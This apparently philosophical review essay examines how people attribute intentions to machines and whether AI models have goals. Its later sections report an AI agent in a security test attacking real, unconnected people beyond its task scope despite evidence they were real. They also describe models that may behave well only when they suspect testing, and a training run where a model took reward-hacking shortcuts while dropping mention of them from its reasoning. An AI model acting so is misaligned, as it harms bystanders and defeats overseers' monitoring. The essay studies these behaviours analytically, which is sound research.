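In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes. Two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They asked 34 of the students simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end of her description. The others described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds.

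Heider and Simmel asked another 36 students to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, domineering or the like, and 33 thought the disc had gone into the house for safety. Such close agreement suggests the students were responding to the film rather than expressing their own temperaments. For instance, sudden impacts looked like a fight, and the small triangle and the disc seemed to be allies because they arrived and left together.

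A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, though the questions encouraged this by asking what kind of person each shape was. Their stories varied much more. One student saw a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and another saw a couple quarrelling over a child. When the movement suggested a single story less clearly, observers had to supply more of it themselves.

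Words can also lead people to ascribe intentions to machines. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, from the 1960s, used keywords from what a user typed to produce a therapist's questions. Users readily credited it with understanding. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she was using it. He called such reactions "powerful delusional thinking", a description the philosopher Uwe Peters (2026) discusses in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* The secretary's request is weak evidence of delusion, since people also want privacy when they write a diary. We also do not know how many of ELIZA's users believed that it understood them.

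Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass used controlled experiments to look for social responses to machines. People are usually more positive about an interviewer's performance when the interviewer asks than when someone else does. In a 1994 study, Nass and his colleagues tested whether this also applies to computers. A desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. As if to spare the first computer's feelings, students who answered on it gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other one.

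Reeves and Nass also reported a kind of team loyalty. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of on-screen conversational agents, summarizes their finding that people whose computer was on their own team, which might just mean that both were "blue", thought better of it and cooperated with it more than people whose computer had a different colour.

Reeves and Nass explained such results by evolution, arguing that only living creatures behaved socially in our ancestors' world, so the brain still responds automatically to anything that does. They expected everyone to respond this way, however experienced with computers. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and did not find the effect. The average rating was 5.7 in both conditions. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had adapted the experiment from Nass,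 Moon and Carney's *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999) to robots, and also failed to find the effect.

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The original experiment had just ten people in each condition, so the effect may have been smaller than it looked. She also points out that people in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers were connected, and been polite on both. In any case, the politeness experiment no longer supports the claim that everyone responds socially to any computer. Even in the 1990s, it showed only that people behaved politely, which they could do without believing that the computer had intentions.

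### One robot, many explanations

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked about intentions more directly. Their InStance questionnaire has 34 photo stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. Each has two explanations of what iCub is doing, one mechanical, such as a malfunction, and one mental, such as curiosity. The 106 participants, all Italian speakers, moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental).

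The average score was 40.7, a slight preference for mechanical explanations. But averages for single stories ranged from 10 to 78, although the robot and its facial expression were the same in every story. The 11 stories that include one person average about 54, and the 21 that show nobody, or only an arm, average about 35. Marchesi and colleagues say they found no difference between social and solitary stories, but they analyzed which answers were correlated and did not compare the averages. The stories also differ in what iCub does, so the presence of a person may not explain the higher scores.

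Observers also disagreed widely with one another. One story had an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 42, which means that most people put the slider near one end or the other, in almost equal numbers. Among the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. Age, gender and education did not predict which way a participant leaned.

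The questionnaire has no good human comparison, because the calibration of motors can't explain a person's glance. Other researchers have compared people and robots by asking participants how intentional a given behaviour is. According to *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, participants in two such studies gave largely similar ratings to both. However, they judged written descriptions or pictures, and Marchesi and colleagues add that participants in one study were less confident about the robot.

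*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022), a review of 155 studies, found that a robot's behaviour, appearance and identity affect what mental states people ascribe to it, as do the person's age and motivation. People tend to ascribe mental states more to robots than to computers and more to humans than to robots, but this order seems to depend on how socially the machine behaves. The review also found conflicts between what people report and what their behaviour or brain activity suggests.

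### How many people ascribe a mind to a chatbot

Survey results about chatbots vary widely with the question asked. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. Fifty-seven percent chose a number above 1, allowing at least some possibility that it is conscious, but the median rating was only 6. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports another survey, in which about 20 percent of a representative sample of US adults said that sentient AI already exists.

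Consciousness and intention are different, and people seem to treat some of the capacities involved in acting differently from feelings. In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for a group of capacities that included planning, choosing and deciding, but 12 for a group that included fear and pleasure.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate language models on 40 capacities, then statistically grouped those that received similar ratings. Having intentions and holding beliefs fell into the same group as having free will and being self-aware, while reasoning and remembering fell into another. In a second survey, five capacities from the first group, including having intentions, averaged 2.2 on a seven-point scale, while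 five from the second averaged 5.2.

Many people thus readily say that a model reasons or plans but hesitate to say that it has intentions. This is closer to Searle's view than to the functionalists', although the grouping doesn't explain why people rate these capacities alike. A survey about "planning" may therefore find much more intentional agency than one about "intentions", even with the same participants and model.

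Ascriptions did not clearly increase as the models improved. In an earlier survey, 33 percent of participants ruled out any consciousness in ChatGPT, and 43 percent did so when Colombatto and colleagues asked again 13 months later. Chen and colleagues' ratings for reasoning and similar capacities fell from 5.6 in November 2024 to 5.2 in August 2025, while those for intentions and similar capacities hardly changed. Each comparison involves different participants and somewhat different procedures. Both also predate the models of 2026 and concern chatbots, so they don't show how people regard an AI agent they have watched work on a task for hours.

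### Framing, wording and experience

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people's beliefs about language models depend on how others present the models. They randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or one of three videos, all under five minutes. The videos corresponded to Dennett's three stances. One explained the mechanism that produces text, one presented models as tools for certain tasks, and one presented them as possible companions with their own intentions.

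| Rating from 1 to 7 | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, remembering and similar capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotions, intentions and similar capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and they found it again nine months later with 604 new participants. By contrast, people who watched the video explaining the mechanism ascribed about as much to the models as people who watched no video. Ratings for intentions and emotions were already so low that they could hardly have fallen further, but ratings for reasoning had room to fall.

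This counts against the idea that people ascribe minds to chatbots only because they don't know how chatbots work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends teaching people how these systems produce their answers, but warns that conversation can still lead people to interpret a system in human terms even when it is recognisably not human. A five-minute lesson is short, though, and a longer one might do more.

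The wording of what people read about AI may matter less than its general message. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared how people wrote about AI before and after reading material with or without human-like descriptions of it. For language models, the results were about 18 times more likely if the descriptions made no difference than if they did. People who read about the dangers of AI did use more human-like language afterwards. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the corresponding ratio was only 2.7 to 1, which statisticians would usually call weak.

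A chatbot's own statements have a clearer effect. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarizes a survey in which people's impressions of consciousness depended more on whether a model reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion than on how much it seemed to know. A typical example of such reflection is "I might be wrong", which a developer can get a model to say by changing its instructions, without making it any better at judging its own reliability. In the survey, the same cue also made some people more inclined to ascribe consciousness and others less.

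A conversational style similarly affects people's sense that they are dealing with somebody. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated most of a 2019 experiment on this and found the effect again, although the effects were generally smaller. This fits Heyselaar's suggestion that social responses to a technology weaken as it becomes familiar, but a single near-replication cannot establish a trend.

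Evidence is mixed on how experience with machines affects what people ascribe to them. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a US survey in which people more familiar with AI ascribed more consciousness to language models. Marchesi and colleagues found no such effect of familiarity with robots. In Chen and colleagues' second study, people answered factual questions with the help of Theta, an invented model that contradicted itself in half of its answers. Among people who had seen the companion or tool video, those who had used Theta rated models lower on reasoning and similar capacities than those who had seen the same video but not yet used it. So experience may raise or lower ascriptions depending on how well the machine performs. It is also possible that people who already think highly of chatbots use them more.

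### Whether people mean it literally

Somebody who says "ChatGPT is conscious" may not believe it. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind this sentence, and notes that much of his analysis also applies to other mental states. A company may advertise its companion chatbot as an "empathetic friend" while stating on a help page that it is not sentient. A survey respondent may give the answer she thinks researchers expect. A user may play along because it makes the conversation more enjoyable, as we do when we follow a cartoon character's story. Another may treat the chatbot as conscious to be on the safe side, without having decided whether it is. Others do believe it, and a few may be deluded.

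Peters tells these people apart by whether they rely on the claim when they reason and plan, and whether they maintain it when they meet evidence against it. Suppose a user says that her booking agent is trying to save her money. If she believes this, she should be surprised to learn that it favors hotels that pay its maker a commission, but she may not be if she was only using a convenient phrase.

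On Dennett's account, someone can use beliefs and desires to predict what a robot will do without supposing that they exist inside it. Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few researchers have asked people whether they think these states exist inside robots.

Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) put this question to 66 Swedish speakers in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* Participants chose the statement that best matched their view, first about today's robots and then about robots in general, including future ones:

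| View | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They lack, or cannot have, thoughts and intentions | 71% | 52% |
| Don't know | 24% | 30% |
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 5% | 18% |

After answering a series of questions about thinking and consciousness, 60 of the 66 gave the same answer as before about robots in principle, which suggests that their opinions were fairly settled. The study was a small pilot with a convenience sample whose median age was 27, and chatbot users might answer differently. Still, only three people said that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, so it would be rash to take everyday remarks about what a robot wants as statements of belief.

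### What people say, what they do and what they can predict

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people who ascribe more to ChatGPT are more likely to follow its advice. Participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They were then shown an answer labelled as ChatGPT's, which actually came from an earlier participant, and could change their own. When the two answers differed, participants switched 58 percent of the time.

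People who ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general, but they followed its advice no more often, and if anything slightly less. People who ascribed more intelligence to it did follow its advice more often. Asking only about trust would therefore have given a false picture of how people who ascribe consciousness to ChatGPT respond to its advice.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap. Their companion video led people to ascribe more capacities to language models, but people gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time whichever video they had watched. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the video about the mechanism agreed with Theta 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for all participants. So learning about the mechanism made people somewhat more careful, even though it did not change how much of a mind they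 ascribed to the model.

People may judge a robot's behaviour to be about as intentional as a person's without treating the robot like a person. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of everyday considerateness to robots and found that people did not show them the consideration they show each other. Conversely, Peters points out that someone may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it.

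People can rely on a machine without ascribing intentions to it, as they do with calculators. They also distrust some people because of the intentions they ascribe to them. Behaviour is therefore not the true measure of what people believe. Following a chatbot's advice mainly shows that a person thinks the advice is likely to be right.

Prediction matters most for Dennett's criterion. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument that we can predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with suitable beliefs and goals. The argument is plausible for the tone and general content of a reply. But *The Embodied Hijack* reports evidence that users misjudge what language models can do, because they take fluent answers as a sign of understanding even when the models' performance on unfamiliar tasks suggests otherwise. The intentional stance may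 therefore predict what a model will attempt better than whether it will succeed.

Participants in the experiments described so far were not asked to predict what a machine would do next, so the results don't show whether the people who ascribe intentions most also predict best. Researchers could easily test this directly. They could show two groups the same ten bookings by an AI agent, encourage one group to think about the agent's goals and give the other a mechanical rule, and then ask both what the agent will do when the cheapest flight sells out. If the first group predicted better in many such cases, its ascriptions would be useful in Dennett's sense, whatever its members believed about the agent's inner life.

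### Whether an easily triggered ascription is a mistake

We know that Heider and Simmel's triangles did not want anything because the shapes were pieces of cardboard that somebody moved a little between exposures. The students' answers don't show this. If Heider and Simmel had filmed three people from above and replaced them with shapes, the students might have told much the same stories, and the stories could have been true. Heider and Simmel explained that they were studying how interpretations depend on what people see, not whether the interpretations are correct.

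Chen and colleagues' companion video raised people's ratings of chatbots without changing any model. If everyone understood the scale the same way, the higher and lower average ratings cannot both be accurate. But we can't tell from the experiment which is closer to the truth, because the people who watched no video may have underestimated the models.

These studies weaken the argument that a chatbot probably has intentions because so many people sense them. If a phrase such as "I might be wrong" makes people ascribe more to a model regardless of how it works, their impression adds little to the evidence. It would be equally wrong to argue that a model has no goals because people tend to see goals everywhere, since people with that tendency can still be right in a particular case.

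People who think all action rests on ascription will care more about how much observers disagree. When some people explain a photograph of a robot in mental terms and others explain the same photograph in mechanical terms, there is not yet a settled convention for ascribing intentions to that robot.

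## Whether goals inside current AI models guide their behaviour

Researchers who want to know what a language model is aiming at can look beyond its replies. They can record every number the model computes while it writes a sentence, change some of those numbers, and let it continue. But while the programmers of a BDI agent label its stored entries as beliefs or goals, nobody has labelled a language model's numbers this way, so researchers first have to work out what the numbers represent.

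### Reading and altering internal states

A language model contains layers of artificial neurons, and a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, dealt with this by training a second network to reproduce the activity of the neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The second network has 30 million units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers read the passages of text that activate it most. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

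The researchers then trace how the features influence one another and test the result on the original model. When they ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the active features suggest that it represents Texas as an intermediate step. When they suppress the Texas features and activate the ones for California, it answers "Sacramento", so the representation of Texas was helping to produce the original answer.

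Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. So finding no goal in a given case tells us little, but we learn much more when they change a state and the model's output changes as they predicted.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

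Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model writes one word at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then look for one that rhymed, rather than choose the last word first and write towards it.

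*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the line ended in "a powerful habit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the feature for the rhyme itself gave "jaguar". The researchers also inserted words the model had not selected. Activating "green" in a poem about moonlight produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." They tried "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time.

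The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. The "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit". This resembles an intention more than a forecast does, because the model represents a future outcome and selects intermediate steps that fit it. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had improvised the rest or had planned them in a way their features didn't capture.

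The model may only be imitating the rhyming verse it learned from, though poets also learn to rhyme from human verse. This would not contradict the experiment, which tested what the mechanism does and not where it came from. Searle's followers can therefore accept the result and still deny that the model has intentions of its own. They can say that the feature is about rabbits only because people write about rabbits, and that the wish for a poem belongs to the user. A functionalist will reply that a state which selects an end and adjusts the means to it plays part of the role of an intention, even if the user asked for the poem.

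### Information that a model has but does not use

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why being able to predict a language model's later words from its earlier internal states is not enough to show that it plans, although other researchers have claimed to find plans on that basis alone. If a model only wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an observer could probably predict many later numbers from its internal states, but the model would need no plan to write them.

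Hanna and Ameisen count an internal state as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular later word and also causes it to prepare for that word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so this representation does not cause it to prepare for "Austin".

Researchers tested open models from the Qwen-3 family with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely continuation is "an accountant", and a model has to anticipate "accountant" to get "an" right. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. Suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an", strengthening these features fivefold made "an"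 much more likely.

The same models did less well at verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time. They often identified the rhyme early, but even the larger ones did not choose their earlier words to lead up to it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had done. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports implicit planning, including preparation for the rhyme, in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggests one reason for such disagreements. It distinguishes places in a model where researchers can read off the coming rhyme from places where replacing the stored state makes the line end on a different rhyme. Only the second kind is evidence that the model uses the information.

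All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so they may tell us little about how far ahead the leading models plan. Their plans are also short, with a rhyme governing only one line, whereas an agent that books a trip has to keep to its goal for dozens of steps. The agent may not need an internal state that lasts that long, because its instructions and notes contain the goal and it rereads them at each step, much as a person uses a shopping list. The question for such an agent is whether what it reads about its goal and circumstances affects its behaviour as a belief or a goal would.

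### What should vary and what should not

An intention explains behaviour only in combination with beliefs, so it should affect how behaviour changes when beliefs or incentives change. List's test for causal control covers beliefs. The booking agent should switch to a train because the flight is full, however the news is worded. Incentives change if the user's employer offers to pay for any ticket. An agent that was trying to save her money should then stop giving weight to the price, but one that merely had a habit of booking the cheapest ticket would keep doing so.

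*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines this kind of test with an examination of the model's internal representations. A language model had to move through a grid with obstacles to reach a goal square. Researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones as they varied the size of the grid, the number of obstacles and the arrangement of goals. The model did worse on harder grids, but about equally well when they changed a grid without making it harder. This is evidence against the possibility that it had learned a few fixed routes.

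The researchers could also decode a rough map of the agent's and the goal's positions from the model's internal states, and the agent's actions broadly agreed with this map. The agreement is useful because a map can be wrong, and an agent that follows a wrong map to the wrong square is acting on something like a mistaken belief. But decoding a map doesn't establish that the agent uses it to choose its actions, for the reason Hanna and Ameisen give. A stronger test would be to move the goal on the internal map, but not on the real grid, and see whether the agent changes direction.

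A follower of Dennett could consider only the behaviour, since describing the agent as "trying to reach the goal square" is already enough to predict its moves. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's pragmatism would add little, because people hardly disagree about how to describe an agent in a maze. The experiment is most useful to those who think a machine can possess intentions, and they will want to know whether the result holds outside a grid.

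### How stable a model's preferences are

If a language model had goals that extended beyond one task, we would expect it to rank outcomes fairly consistently. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) summarizes the result: a single ranking fitted each model's choices quite well, and the fit was better for larger models. The fit also held when the questions were reworded and when they were translated into seven languages.

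*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models choose between films. With random sampling switched off, they gave the same answer to the same question at least 96 percent of the time, but we would expect that of almost any program. The four larger models also ranked the films similarly when the question about their preference was reworded, which is more informative. The correlation between rankings was about 0.85, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the question was which film to recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the earlier rankings fell to about 0.3.

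This drop is not a sign of incoherence, because a critic who loves slow documentaries may well recommend a comedy to strangers. But the stable ranking need not be a preference. As the paper's title indicates, the models lean towards films that critics admire, and a model trained on thousands of reviews could reproduce the critics' ranking without caring about any film.

Several studies from 2026 find models' preferences less stable than Mazeika and colleagues did. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied the reasons for and against an option and tested whether a model's choices in some cases predicted its choices in others. Even the most capable models were significantly incoherent, and greater capability did not by itself make them more coherent. They were more coherent when they had time to reason before answering. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* argues that a model's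 preferences also change with the setting in which a company deploys it, a larger change than a rewording.

Averages can also hide why a model chooses as it does. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave each of 30 models 960 choices between a short-term and a long-term option, varying the delay, the size of the reward, the labels and the order of the options. Two models might both choose the long-term option 40 percent of the time, one because it weighs the delay and the other because it tends to pick whichever option comes first. We can tell them apart by swapping the order, and only the model that weighs the delay gives us any reason to speak of a preference.

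*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models state with the principles their choices follow in detailed scenarios. It suggests that systematic, context-appropriate departures from stated principles in future models could be a sign of intentional states, or even of something close to consciousness. That seems much too generous, because a model could have learned one pattern for answering questions about principles and another for handling scenarios. The two would then differ systematically without an intention behind either.

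Unstable preferences weaken the case that the model as a whole has goals. They are weaker evidence against goals that belong to a character or a single conversation, because we would expect a model that plays many characters to show different preferences in different settings. Dennett can accept this, since he attributes goals only where they help with prediction. Defenders of the view that goals are borrowed will say that the setting supplies the preference, but there is no preference to explain if the same model in the same setting reverses its choice when someone swaps two labels.

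### An attack that new evidence did not stop

The most detailed recent study of an AI agent under changed conditions arose from an accident. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs it took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code accepted into the software project of somebody unconnected with the test. It had described the people involved as "personas", apparently meaning they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm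 resulted.

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real, unrelated person on the real internet. They let Mythos 5 resume the task while another program simulated the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

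After about four additions, Mythos 5's outputs described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not, but its rate of attack did not fall. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 samples.

Mythos 5 may have carried out the attack because it was pursuing its task so single-mindedly that it gave no weight to harming a stranger. Or it may have been following a course of action already laid out in the summary, and the new information never affected what it did. In that case the attack would be a local habit, more like that of a thermostat that keeps switching on a device that now cools the room instead of heating it.

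Some of the evidence favours single-mindedness. The explicit prohibition made a large difference, so the summary did influence what the model did. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that began with a record of failed attempts to solve the task, not with an attack under way. Mythos 5 still went as far as trying to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. When a model did not go that far, the researchers examined its written reasoning to find out why:

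| Model | Tried to deliver the attack | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
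| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom of the table behaved alike in this respect, but their written reasons lead us to different predictions. If the obstacles disappeared, we would expect GPT-5.5 to attack sometimes and Opus 5.5 to keep refusing. A record of behaviour alone would not support this distinction, but intentions should, if the written reasons are accurate. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that many transcripts mixed several reasons and that some were hard to interpret.

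### Saying one thing and doing another

Models other than Mythos 5 also gave answers that conflicted with their actions. When the researchers repeated the incident, six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it suspected too often that its surroundings were simulated. But when they asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear conflict between answers and actions in just three models.

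A gap of this kind doesn't show that a model lacks intentions. A smoker may sincerely say that cigarettes are killing her and then light one. But we know that the same woman is speaking and smoking. With a language model, the questions and the task are separate continuations of the same text, and the model may be playing a careful assistant in one and a determined hacker in the other. Such role-playing explains the gap well, and it also means that we can learn little about what guided the hacker from the assistant's opinion about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a different but compatible explanation, which is that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

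Järviniemi and colleagues also argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". It inferred, for example, that the target was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. All 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument they identified supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the target was real, and a model could use good arguments to conclude that he was and would need bad ones only to avoid that conclusion. A better sign of bias is that Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, which makes incompetence an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias was probably towards completing the task, but they describe their evidence about its cause as relatively indirect.

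The incident challenges the view that machines only borrow human goals. The goal of getting the protected data came from the testers, but nobody at the institute wanted an attack on a stranger. Johnson and Verdicchio would trace the attack to the people who trained the model and gave it internet access. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it does not explain why evidence about the target had so little effect. For Dennett's purposes, the assumption that the model wanted to finish the task predicted its conduct much better than the concern for real people it expressed when asked. The investigators put "motivations" in quotation marks, which, for those who hold that intentions are ascribed to everyone, is a sign that the convention for machines is still unsettled.

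Later Anthropic models attacked far less, but they also recognised far more often that they were being tested for good conduct. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. The newer models may therefore have better goals, or they may behave well when they think someone is checking. The second would be worse for safety, but it would also be a case of a belief changing what a model does, which is what we look for when we test for intentions.

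### Whether a model can report its own reasons

Giddens's test of whether agents can explain what they do is informative about a language model only if the model's explanations depend on what produced its behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which a model's explanation of its answer did not match its computation, because it had learned to do sums and to explain them separately. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two sets of features in parallel. One gave an estimate of about 92, and the other produced the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

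This failure is less serious than it may appear. People can't describe how their brains retrieve the sum of 6 and 9 either, and Giddens was asking for reasons, not mechanisms. Someone who adds up a bill knows that she is doing it to find out what she owes. *Active Inference* by Wilson and colleagues has a related requirement for agents, which is that an observer must be able to trace the action to the system's internal states. By that standard, the model's addition is explicable even though the model's own explanation is wrong.

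A small training run at Google, which was not part of any product, is more troubling because it involved what a model was trying to get away with, or at least what it was rewarded for. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to the safety of Gemini 4 Argon, and the company's full report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), examines the run. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

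Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number of unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46.

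In a comparable run without this penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. This doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything, because training that penalises certain words will make them rarer whether or not the model represents anyone as an observer to be deceived. To support a claim of deception, researchers would have to show that the model omitted shortcuts selectively, for example by mentioning them when it had reason to think that nobody would read its reasoning.

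Ward reviews several other experiments that suggest models can report some facts about themselves. In one, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions, using examples that never mentioned risk-taking as a trait. The models could then describe themselves as inclined to take risks. Some could also report whether training had given them a hidden tendency that only a particular trigger would set off, even when the trigger was absent. The models can't have copied these answers from other people's descriptions of them, because no such descriptions existed. They may still have been playing a character, since a model that has learned to act like a gambler will probably also talk like one. That explanation works less well for the hidden tendency, which doesn't belong to any familiar type of person.

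Felix Binder and colleagues tested more directly whether a model has information about itself that others lack. They asked models to predict their own responses in imagined situations. On simple tasks, but not on more complex ones, a model predicted its own responses better than a second model did, even after the researchers trained the second one on records of the first one's behaviour. Ward takes such results as evidence of some ability to introspect, but knows of no test of whether a model can evaluate its own goals and change them as a result.

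Functionalists would count accurate self-report as further evidence of organised internal states, but they would not rule out such states without it, since animals act on goals they cannot describe. Searle would ask whether the system is conscious of anything it reports, which none of these experiments addresses. A follower of Dennett would treat a model's account of its goals as another prediction to check against its behaviour. The Gemini run is harder to reconcile with Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's approach. They rely on Mills, for whom a motive is adequate if it satisfies whoever is asking. By that standard, training improved the model's accounts of itself, because they gave a reader less to object to. But the reader still had to examine the solution to find out whether the model had taken a shortcut.
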